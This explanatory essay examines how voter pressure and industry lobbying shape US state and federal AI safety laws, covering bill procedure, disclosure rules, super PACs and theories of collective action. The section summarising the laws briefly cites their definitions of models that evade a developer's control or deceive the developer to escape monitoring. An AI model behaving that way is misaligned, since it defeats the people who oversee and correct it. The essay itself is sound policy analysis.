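# How constituent pressure and industry lobbying shape AI safety legislation

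## How an AI safety bill becomes law, and who can press on it

AI safety laws require companies that train the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or limit the risk that those models cause severe harm. In the United States, California enacted the first such law in September 2025, and New York followed that December. Illinois became the third state in July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress was still arguing over its own version at the end of 2026.

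Legislators considering AI safety bills face pressure from their constituents and from the companies the bills would regulate. Constituents, the people who live in a legislator's district, call, write, petition and vote. The companies pay lobbyists, propose amendments and put money into elections. Some stages of a bill are much easier for one side to influence than for the other.

### What the laws require

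The three state laws share much of their wording. All apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All reserve the heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The harm they address is narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased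 hiring software, deepfakes and job losses fall outside this definition, though voters may have them in mind when they tell pollsters they want AI regulated.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework online and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so each company chooses its own promises. If a company breaks them, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue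 for a company at the $500 million threshold. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising little, but the public will be able to see what it promised.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but all three require a report within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow here too, since theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, so voters will see little of them beyond an anonymised annual summary.

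California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by the state-policy firm MultiState.

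Outside audits are the newest element. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the annual audit in Illinois as a duty with no equivalent in the California or New York acts. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill with its amendments written in), neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, not whether the model is safe. California has since moved partway toward outside audits. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had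 signed bills to set up a registry of AI auditors and to designate independent organisations that assess new frontier models.

### From a draft to the governor's desk

California's procedure is a fair guide to other states', though the details differ. Anyone can propose a bill, but only a legislator can introduce one. The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* gives the limit as 35 bills per member in each two-year session, so a bill's supporters first need to persuade a legislator who has not reached that limit. The floor analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A good deal of the pressure on AI bills comes from organisations like these, which are neither ordinary constituents nor industry.

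The bill then goes to one or more policy committees, which can amend it, pass it on or take no action. Members of the public can write to the committee or speak at its hearing. Lobbyists can do the same and also meet the staff who draft amendments. An amendment can change a single number or replace the whole bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the bill's formal opening clause with the AI safety act. Amendments can strengthen a bill as well as weaken it. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 deaths, and the later one gives 50, which brings more risks under the law.

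The bill then goes to the appropriations committee, which estimates its cost and whose process can be hard for constituents to follow. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* explains that a bill generally goes onto a "suspense file" if it would cost the state more than a low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, as little as $50,000 in the Senate). Twice a year, the committees announce the fate of hundreds of these bills in rapid succession. A bill the committee holds is dead for the year, and the chair typically gives no public reason. Because a popular bill can die this way before a floor vote, legislators who don't want to oppose it openly may never have to cast a vote that voters could hold against them. Other states have their own versions of this. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* observes that most state bills stall at some stage without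 being formally rejected.

A bill that survives needs a simple majority on the floor, 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate, and then goes through the same steps in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote to accept the changes, which can happen within days. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the result, 29 votes to 8, on 13 September. Eight days is enough time for a professional lobbyist to respond to amendments, but not long to organize a petition.

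The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, in most states by a two-thirds vote of both houses, but they seldom do. Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures* counts 11,180 full or partial vetoes by governors between 2010 and 2020, of which legislatures overrode 579, or 5.2 per cent. Because overrides are rare, a governor's threat to veto a bill carries weight. *State and Local Government*, a University of Central Florida textbook chapter, points out that the threat alone can be enough to win concessions.

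A bill's terms can still change after the legislature passes it, as happened with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the basis of agreed changes, according to her signing statement, which is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Those changes came in a second bill, called a chapter amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the softening of the act to pressure from the technology industry, which met resistance from sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

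### Federal preemption

Federal law can displace a state law even after the governor has signed it, which is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. Preemption can be total, or it can set only a floor, overriding weaker state laws and leaving stronger ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

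Preemption also changes who counts as a constituent, because it moves the decision to Congress. A Californian who helped push SB 53 through Sacramento has two senators and one representative among the 535 voting members of Congress. A company that has lost in several state capitals can try to win once in Washington. That is hard because a bill must pass both houses, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto what passes. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 at 56 senators and at least 259 House members, with a Republican still in the White House, so neither party could pass a preemption law alone.

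States can also preempt local rules. California's SB 53 voids city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act lets only the state regulate frontier models. Pressing a city council on this subject in either state therefore achieves little beyond publicity.

### The means of pressure, and what the public can see of them

Lobbying here means paid contact with legislators or officials to influence law. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. In an issue advertisement, the sponsor argues about a policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate.

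| Who | Action | Works on | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents | Call, write, meet, petition | Legislators, committees, the governor | None for unpaid contact |
| Constituents | Vote | Who holds office | Secret ballot |
| Constituents | Pass a ballot measure | The law itself, where the state or city allows it | Campaigns report their money under state or local rules |
| Companies | Lobby directly | The text of a bill | Quarterly federal reports above set thresholds; separate state rules |
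| Companies | Act through a trade association | The text of a bill | The association reports; its members often stay unnamed |
| Companies | Run issue advertisements | Voters, and through them legislators | Often none at federal level; some broadcast ads that name a candidate near an election are an exception |
| Companies | Fund a super PAC | Who holds office | The super PAC reports its donors and spending |

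The rows overlap in practice. Advocacy groups also employ lobbyists, and companies sometimes pay for campaigns that look like spontaneous public opinion, a practice called astroturfing. Federal lobbying law does not require anyone to report money spent getting the public to call Congress, which makes astroturfing hard to trace.

Even direct lobbying can go unregistered if a company does little of it. A company with its own lobbyists must register under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act only if at least one employee makes two or more lobbying contacts and spends at least 20 per cent of their time on lobbying (Gross, 2026, *Compliance Webinar*). The company's lobbying costs must also exceed $16,000 in a quarter, according to guidance from the Clerk of the House; for an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a client. An executive who meets a senator once a quarter may therefore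 never appear in the register. Lobbying through trade associations is also harder to trace, although a registrant must identify affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter (GAO, the audit office of Congress, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*). The federal register also omits what companies spend on lobbying in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield, the state capitals where the AI safety laws passed.

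Election spending should be counted separately from lobbying. Companies spend lobbying money on access to people already in office and on work on the text of particular bills, and they report it to Congress. Super PACs spend money to change who holds office, or to frighten those who do, and they report it to the Federal Election Commission. The legal limits also differ. A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may give any amount to a super PAC. A single total would mix quarterly lobbying costs with money that a super PAC may raise in one year and spend in the next. It could also count the same money twice, because the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026) require registered lobbyists to file separate reports of their political contributions, some of which also appear in election records.

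### Holding an opinion and voting on it

Constituents' influence depends mostly on whether a legislator believes that votes are at stake. Polls on AI regulation usually measure which side people take rather than salience, which is how much the issue matters to them when they judge a politician. A majority can favour a bill even when most of the voters who would judge a legislator on it are opposed. Suppose that 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favour an AI safety bill, and 1,000 of them would turn against a legislator who opposed it. Of the 30,000 who oppose the bill, suppose 2,000 would turn against a legislator who supported it. Voting for the bill would then lose the legislator more support than voting against it, even though 70% of voters favour it.

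There are signs that AI matters more to voters than it used to. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports a figure of 56 per cent from one exit poll, and also reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The poll and the ballot measures are both weaker evidence of support for safety law than they look. The poll combined AI and data centers in one question, so a voter angry about electricity bills could answer yes without thinking about frontier models. A voter can also call any number of issues a major factor. The ballot measures are better evidence because people had to act, but they concerned data centers rather than the safety of AI models.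 Representative Bill Foster told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him, though he was arguing for a new House committee on AI at the time.

Constituents and companies sometimes want the same thing. LaCasse reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety rules. We learn little about either side's power from a law that both support, and more from cases where they want different wording. In those cases, which side's pressure changes the text of the law, and under what conditions?

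## The view that visible public pressure can defeat industry lobbying

On this view, whether public pressure defeats industry lobbying depends on how many voters are watching. Most people already want AI rules, so a legislator who expects voters to notice a decision will tend to side with them, whatever the companies spend. Campaigners for AI safety laws would therefore need to show legislators the demand that already exists rather than change many minds.

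Many people who hold this view run campaigns based on it. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes telling everyone involved in the democratic process about superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and persuading each of them to take a stance on policies against it. Public First, a network of super PACs and a nonprofit, supports candidates of both parties who favour AI regulation. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that he would rather have his side's $50 million and 85 per cent of public sentiment than the other side's $100 million and 15 per cent.

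Carson's 85 per cent is a round number from a campaigner, though NOTUS also cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent supported AI safety even if it slowed development. His comparison leaves out the hard part, which is turning poll answers into a threat that legislators take as seriously as $100 million.

### How cover works

The main argument for this view is that visible public support gives legislators cover, letting them cast a risky vote and defend it afterwards. The argument concerns legislators who mildly favour an AI safety bill or have no opinion on it, and many have no opinion. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that around 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI.

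A legislator who supports the bill may lose donations or face a well-funded challenger. In late 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had led the RAISE Act to passage in New York and was running for Congress. The network's leaders said they would "aggressively oppose" others who followed a similar path, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26*. Bores told the Associated Press, in AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), that the companies wanted to make an example of him. If he is right, much of the spending's effect comes from legislators who see it and quietly drop a bill, and nobody can count how many do.

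Visible demand at home also makes opposing the bill risky, and campaigners try to create that risk for particular legislators. When Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a federal bill that would displace state AI laws, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, published a survey and declared that the sponsors' "constituents know it too". The advocacy group Encode and its allies launched a petition among Massachusetts voters, and Billen, in *Voters Warn Trahan*, urged her to put her constituents' safety ahead of corporate interests. In November 2026, Trahan moved to spare stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The petition may have helped, but so may the election that had just given her party the House, and the timing alone can't distinguish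 their effects.

A legislator who backs a campaign has to explain the vote. García Martínez advises campaigners to prepare for this, because a parliamentarian can't justify the decision by saying that some nice people made a compelling pitch. A legislator with 600 letters from constituents has a better answer to give donors, party leaders and journalists.

Lawmakers watch what happens to the first colleagues who support a cause. If nothing bad happens to them, supporting it becomes less risky for others. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes this pattern in ControlAI's British campaign. The first supporters were the hardest to win, and support grew faster after 40 or 50 had joined, as members introduced colleagues and more constituents sent emails. But signing a campaign statement is much less risky for a parliamentarian than defying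 party leaders in a vote. García Martínez was also briefing members throughout, so we can't tell from her account how much the emails added.

Public First offers legislators a second kind of protection. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star" would destroy them for engaging with AI policy. He promised in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that no official who backed safeguards would "stand alone". Adam Kovacevich, founder of the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that both networks spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. But this protection comes from money, and it could work for a bill no constituent has heard of. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million of the $80 million that Public First had raised by June 2026. If friendly super PACs explain why legislators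 dare to support these bills, one part of the industry deserves some of the credit.

Legislators often say that voters support them. In Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation*, a group of legislators from Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia said in 2024 that their constituents wanted guardrails on AI. By late 2025, New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez was claiming "a mandate". State legislators had grown bolder still by September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarises reporting by Politico. Utah representative Doug Fiefia had abandoned an AI and child safety bill under pressure from the industry and the White House, but planned to bring it back after beating an incumbent whom Leading the Future supported.

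Politicians have an obvious reason to credit their voters, so industry testimony is stronger evidence for this view. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said that lawmakers became more attracted to the issue as polls turned more negative or showed more support for regulation.

### Why visibility should matter

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold gave an influential account of when voters can hold a legislator responsible. The key condition, which he called traceability, is that voters can perceive a harm, connect it to a government decision and see what their representative contributed to that decision. Congressional leaders who want to protect their members can prevent voters from tracing a harm, for instance by putting an unpopular provision inside a large package or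 handing the decision to an agency.

AI safety laws do badly on the first of these conditions because voters can't perceive a catastrophe that a law prevented, and a weak law may do no visible damage for years. Campaigners therefore have to get voters to judge legislators on how they voted rather than on the results, which helps explain why campaigners publicise sponsors' names and press for recorded votes.

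Another part of Arnold's argument gives this view more support. He thought that legislators also worry about the opinions inattentive voters might form if a challenger or a campaign group told them about a vote. Most of a district can therefore ignore an AI bill while it is in committee and still influence it, because the legislator may anticipate how voters would react to an advertisement about the vote.

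Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger formalised a similar idea in *Legislators and Interest Groups* (1986). In their model, a legislator has limited time and wants votes. An interest group offers money or other help, which the legislator can turn into votes by campaigning. But working for the group loses votes among constituents who know about the policy and dislike it. The group has to offer enough to make up for those lost votes, so it must offer more when voters are informed and opposed than when they are indifferent or ignorant. This is true even if the voters haven't hired a lobbyist or organised.

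The model also implies that raising awareness in one district makes its legislator harder to influence, but the interest group can turn to another. It will look for a legislator who is good at delivering what it wants, perhaps through a seat on the right committee, and whose constituents don't mind. This matters most for blocking a bill, since opponents may need only one committee chair whose own voters have never heard of it.

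There is some evidence that business loses on prominent issues. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses across many sectors. According to an essay in *American Affairs*, he examined well over 2,000 issues and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. This is because issues on which all of business agrees are often ones that voters notice too, which gives politicians a reason to resist.

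Smith's finding may apply less well to AI safety. The industry is divided, with Anthropic supporting rules that other companies oppose. Many disputes also concern technical details, such as which incidents a developer must report, that would interest a handful of companies and almost no voters. A company lobbying over such details is in a different position from the Chamber in a national fight over taxes or labour law.

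Pepper Culpepper distinguishes quiet politics, which most voters ignore, from noisy politics, which they follow. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers, a quiet subject, in several countries. Culpepper (2012) summarizes the result in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." In quiet politics, managers benefit from their lobbying capacity and from the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. A scandal can change this. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, gives the example of the energy company Enron, whose collapse drew attention to accounting firms' conflicts of interest. Once the public cares about such a subject, journalists have a reason to learn the details and politicians have a reason to take a position. Officials then have sources of information other than business, and a reason to use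 them.

In a later article, *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, Culpepper judged that low-visibility business influence still "seems alive and well" after a decade of populism. He adds that populist parties in power are as willing as others to make backroom deals with business. Public pressure and quiet influence could easily coexist in AI policy too. Voters may be angry about AI in general while the definition of a safety incident is settled in a meeting that none of them knows about.

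### A worked example

A simplified model shows how much depends on attention. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a good deal of Denzau and Munger's version. Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to oppose a popular AI safety bill. The votes at stake are:

**Votes at stake = N × s × (f − a) × c**

Here N is the number of voters and s is the share who notice how the legislator voted. Among those who notice, f is the share for the bill, a is the share against it, and c is the share who would switch their vote over it.

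Let N be 300,000, roughly the turnout in a US House district. Let f − a be 0.5, for example with 75 per cent of voters supporting the bill and 25 per cent opposing it, and let c be 10 per cent. Opposing the bill then loses a candidate 750 votes if 5 per cent of voters notice, and 3,000 if 20 per cent notice. If the industry's campaign gains 2,000 votes for whichever candidate it helps, opposing the bill loses more votes than the campaign gains once s, the share of voters who notice, exceeds about 13.3 per cent, even if nobody's opinion of the bill changes.

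The table repeats the calculation for different values of c.

| Share who notice (s) | Votes at stake if 5% would switch | If 10% would switch | If 20% would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Attention needed to match 2,000 votes | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Attention and willingness to switch matter equally in this formula, and in practice they probably rise together. The blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argues that when an issue is more salient, voters are more likely to change their vote over it, so politicians give voters' wishes more weight relative to donors'. He also expects a fight between two large super PACs to increase salience by itself. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that industry-backed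 groups made AI more visible to voters through their own spending. A company that pays for advertisements about AI regulation may therefore raise s and help its opponents.

The formula makes the view look stronger than it is in a few ways. It assumes that supporters and opponents of the bill are equally likely to switch votes, but publicity won't help if a smaller, more committed opposition cancels out the majority. It also treats opinion as fixed, but an industry campaign may aim to shrink f − a by persuading people that the bill will eliminate jobs. And 3,000 votes is only 1 per cent of the district, so a legislator in a safe seat can ignore them, along with the industry's 2,000.

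Primaries are harder for the campaigners. With 60,000 primary voters and the other assumptions unchanged, only 600 votes are at stake if 20 per cent of voters notice. If the industry's campaign were still worth 2,000 votes, two-thirds of the primary electorate would have to notice to offset it.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, industry should win fights that few people see, such as amending a definition or stopping a bill in committee, and lose recorded votes on questions that voters understand. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws fits this prediction well. It passed the House, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, as San Jose Inside's *California AI Rules Safe after Senate Strips Moratorium from Budget Bill* reports.

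Industry heavily influenced the negotiations that weakened California's and New York's rules before they became law, according to Transformer's *AI’s next big blue battleground*. Tony He, who studies firms' political connections, offers a general explanation in an article from the Strategic Management Society. Elected politicians' actions are easy to observe, so they may limit any favours for companies to less visible steps.

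Connecticut's experience is harder to reconcile with this view. In 2024 a lobbyist for the Consumer Technology Association emailed state senator James Maroney a suggested version of his AI bill with all but one section removed. Maroney attacked this sort of lobbying at an online news conference, which so many lobbyists joined that one of the invited legislators couldn't get in. The bill failed despite the publicity. After two failed attempts at a comprehensive law, Maroney told Pluribus News that he would focus on AI in employment because those were the protections "we can get now".

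Vetoes are even harder to explain under this view. A veto is unusually easy to trace because it is a recorded act by one named person, yet governors have vetoed several technology bills that industry opposed. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on high-risk AI and Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one on chatbots, according to PYMNTS. In Vermont, 166 of the state's 482 registered lobbyists weighed in on a data privacy bill before the governor vetoed it, its sponsor Monique Priestley told AP.

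Supporters of this view could reply that few voters were following those bills. They could add that Virginia bars governors from serving consecutive terms, so Youngkin wasn't facing re-election. Both replies are reasonable, but the first would make the theory impossible to disprove if we inferred the level of public attention from whether industry won. A fair test needs a measure of public attention from before the decision, such as news coverage or the number of letters from constituents.

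Legislators can also respond to visible demand without passing anything. Transformer found that many of the AI bills introduced in Illinois in 2026 were "messaging bills", which signal a legislator's intentions to voters and probably won't leave committee. Across the states, only 9.5 per cent of bills affecting private-sector AI passed in 2025, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count that Pluribus News cites. Public pressure is misdirected when voters reward legislators for introducing a bill and never check what happened to it.

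### Whether attention lasts long enough

A law also has to survive after public attention fades. Officials may have years to apply or amend it, and companies keep paying lobbyists throughout, while most constituents are busy with other things. A company that fails to stop a bill can later ask for the law to be delayed.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature voted in 2025 to delay it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when they are using AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

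Fading attention only partly explains the law's replacement. Polis had himself pressed for a weaker law, as Fortune (2026) reports, and Colorado was facing suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department. The law also dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Still, Colorado replaced it even though public concern about AI was high. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll that AP cites, about three-quarters of Americans said that government was doing too little to regulate AI.

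Campaigners reply that they have built organisations to keep watching when voters don't. Carson promised never to leave officials who back safeguards alone, "not this year, not next year, not ever". Groups that favour tougher rules can now afford a sustained presence in state capitals, according to PYMNTS. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in the US, and it can presumably ask many of the same people to write again. When federal preemption returned a few months after its defeat in the Senate, the Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) announced that the coalition behind that defeat was already fighting back.

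They also expect events to keep public attention on AI. Bores told NOTUS that AI would matter more to voters if it cost them jobs or raised their bills, and García Martínez thinks AI's harms are becoming harder to ignore.

This is a decent reply, but it changes the theory, because standing organisations with paid staff are themselves organised interests that depend on donors as well as constituents. They can warn voters that a legislature is about to weaken a law. That should be enough if Arnold was right that legislators fear what voters might learn, unless legislators decide that voters have stopped caring. Campaigners have one advantage after a law passes, because opponents must get a new bill through the same process to repeal it, though Colorado's legislature did so within two years.

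## The view that organised industry usually prevails over public opinion

People who hold this view would have expected something like Colorado's reversal. They accept that voters can prevail while they are paying attention. But they argue that companies lobby on a law before voters notice it and after voters lose interest, so polls showing support for AI rules are a poor guide to which rules companies will end up following.

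Watchdog groups hold versions of this view, including Public Citizen, which campaigns for consumers, and Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Public Citizen found that industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, a figure cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The argument is that companies have stronger reasons to organise than voters do, and that legislators need the help companies offer. It doesn't assume that anybody takes bribes or that industry always wins.

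### Why companies organise and most voters don't

The economist Mancur Olson explained the difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a law makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to get it passed. Each person therefore has a reason to free ride, or leave the work to others.

Suppose an audit rule would cost five companies $10 million a year each and be worth $5 a year to each of a state's 40 million residents. Its benefits would total $200 million a year and its costs $50 million, so the state should adopt it. But each company would gain from spending up to $10 million a year to stop the rule, while no resident would spend an afternoon supporting it for $5. A company could leave the others to fund the lobbying, but with only five companies, the others can easily see which one isn't paying.

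Some people think AI could kill them, so $5 may badly understate what is at stake for them. The problem remains, though, because one more letter barely changes the chance that the law passes. A better objection is that people also write letters because they think it is right, which Olson's reasoning doesn't explain well.

Arnold's idea that legislators fear voters who aren't yet paying attention still holds if Olson is right, because voters can punish a legislator on election day without organising. Olson's argument is more of a challenge to the political scientist David Truman's claim that officials must heed "potential" groups, which would form if government trampled on their interests. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, point out that on Olson's reasoning these groups may never form, and officials who know this may feel free to ignore them.

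George Stigler, another economist, went further in 1971, concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He was describing industries that want regulation because it keeps competitors out. This part of his theory fits AI safety laws badly. Technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. Later scholars also apply the term "regulatory capture" to companies that use their influence to get weak rules or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors.

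People who accept this theory can still disagree about what to do, because a law that companies influence may be better or worse than no law. Dickinson uses Olson and Stigler to argue against new AI statutes, because the largest technology companies would shape them, and prefers to rely on general laws such as those on fraud and negligence. Watchdogs also expect companies to influence legislation, but they ask for stronger statutes.

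The political scientist James Q. Wilson was less pessimistic than Stigler. He sorted regulatory politics into four types, according to whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or many, and whether its benefits go to a few or many.

| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to act for an unorganised public |
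| **Many pay** | Client politics: a small group quietly gets a favour | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise |

AI safety laws mostly fit Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers pay for them and everyone else benefits. Wilson thought such laws could pass if a politician or campaigner roused the public, often with the help of a scandal. The laws are at risk later, once that person has moved on and the officials who apply them hear mainly from the companies they regulate. AI policy has also involved some interest-group politics since Anthropic began funding the side that favours regulation, so Olson's picture of organised companies facing an unorganised public is no longer quite right.

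### Lobbying as help for allies

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, thought that treating lobbying as a way to buy votes or change minds left too much unexplained. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and their contributions are surprisingly small. In one careful study they discuss, farm groups seemed to win votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

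Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mainly subsidise legislators by giving them free research, political intelligence and staff work. Influencing a bill takes work, and legislators have limited staff time to divide among the several issues they care about. Hall and Deardorff therefore argued that a lobbyist can get more done by helping a friendly legislator than by arguing with a hostile one.

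Suppose a legislator likes both a bill to attract data centers and an AI safety bill, and splits 100 staff hours equally between them. If a lobbyist then adds an hour of work for every hour her staff spend on the data center bill, that bill gets 100 hours of work and the safety bill still gets 50. Each staff hour now yields two hours of work on the data center bill, so she may move some staff time there from the safety bill. She hasn't changed her mind about either bill or taken any money. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias as saying that legislators spend more time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support.

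This help is most valuable when the subject is technical and the office has few staff, as with AI in most state capitals. Few legislators' offices could draft a good definition of a dangerous AI incident, but a company can email them one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more information than anyone else. The same staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could be because companies fund some of the experts, or because the experts notice real mistakes in the drafts.

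But the subsidy need not come from industry. Hall and Deardorff observe that legislators often seek out public interest groups that have almost no electoral resources. The three advocacy groups behind California's SB 53 presumably gave its sponsor the same kind of help. So under this theory, industry has an advantage only if it can supply more of this help than other groups can. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this was the case in early 2024, when industry lobbied much more than anyone else.

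### Recovering a loss after the public looks away

A company that loses the public argument over a bill has several later chances to get what it wanted.

| Where | What a company can seek | Why few voters notice |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | A narrower definition or a higher threshold | The change may be a few words |
| Governor's desk | A veto, or changes in return for a signature | The talks are private |
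| Congress | Preemption of the state law | The clause may sit inside a much larger bill |
| Start date | A delay, then a replacement | The law hasn't yet affected anyone |
| Rulemaking | Exemptions and lenient definitions | Few people read agency notices |

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after intense pressure from the industry and from prominent Democrats, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (2025) recounts.

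A company may need to win at only one stage to stop or weaken a bill, so campaigners have to win at every stage. If they had an 80 per cent chance at each of five independent stages, their law would come through intact only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). In reality the stages aren't independent, because a lopsided vote in the legislature may make a governor more reluctant to use the veto. Companies face the same difficulty when they seek federal preemption, since they then have to get a measure through Congress. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws entered the budget bill with little public discussion, according to Obsolete. Public Citizen then estimated that it would override more than 200 state laws, and 40 state attorneys general opposed it before the Senate voted it down.

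Rulemaking, in which an agency turns a general law into detailed requirements, is likely to suit companies. Interest groups can also reach agencies through legislators. Hall and Miler argue in *What Happens After the Alarm?* that lobbyists help legislators challenge an agency's decisions by doing much of the laborious work involved.

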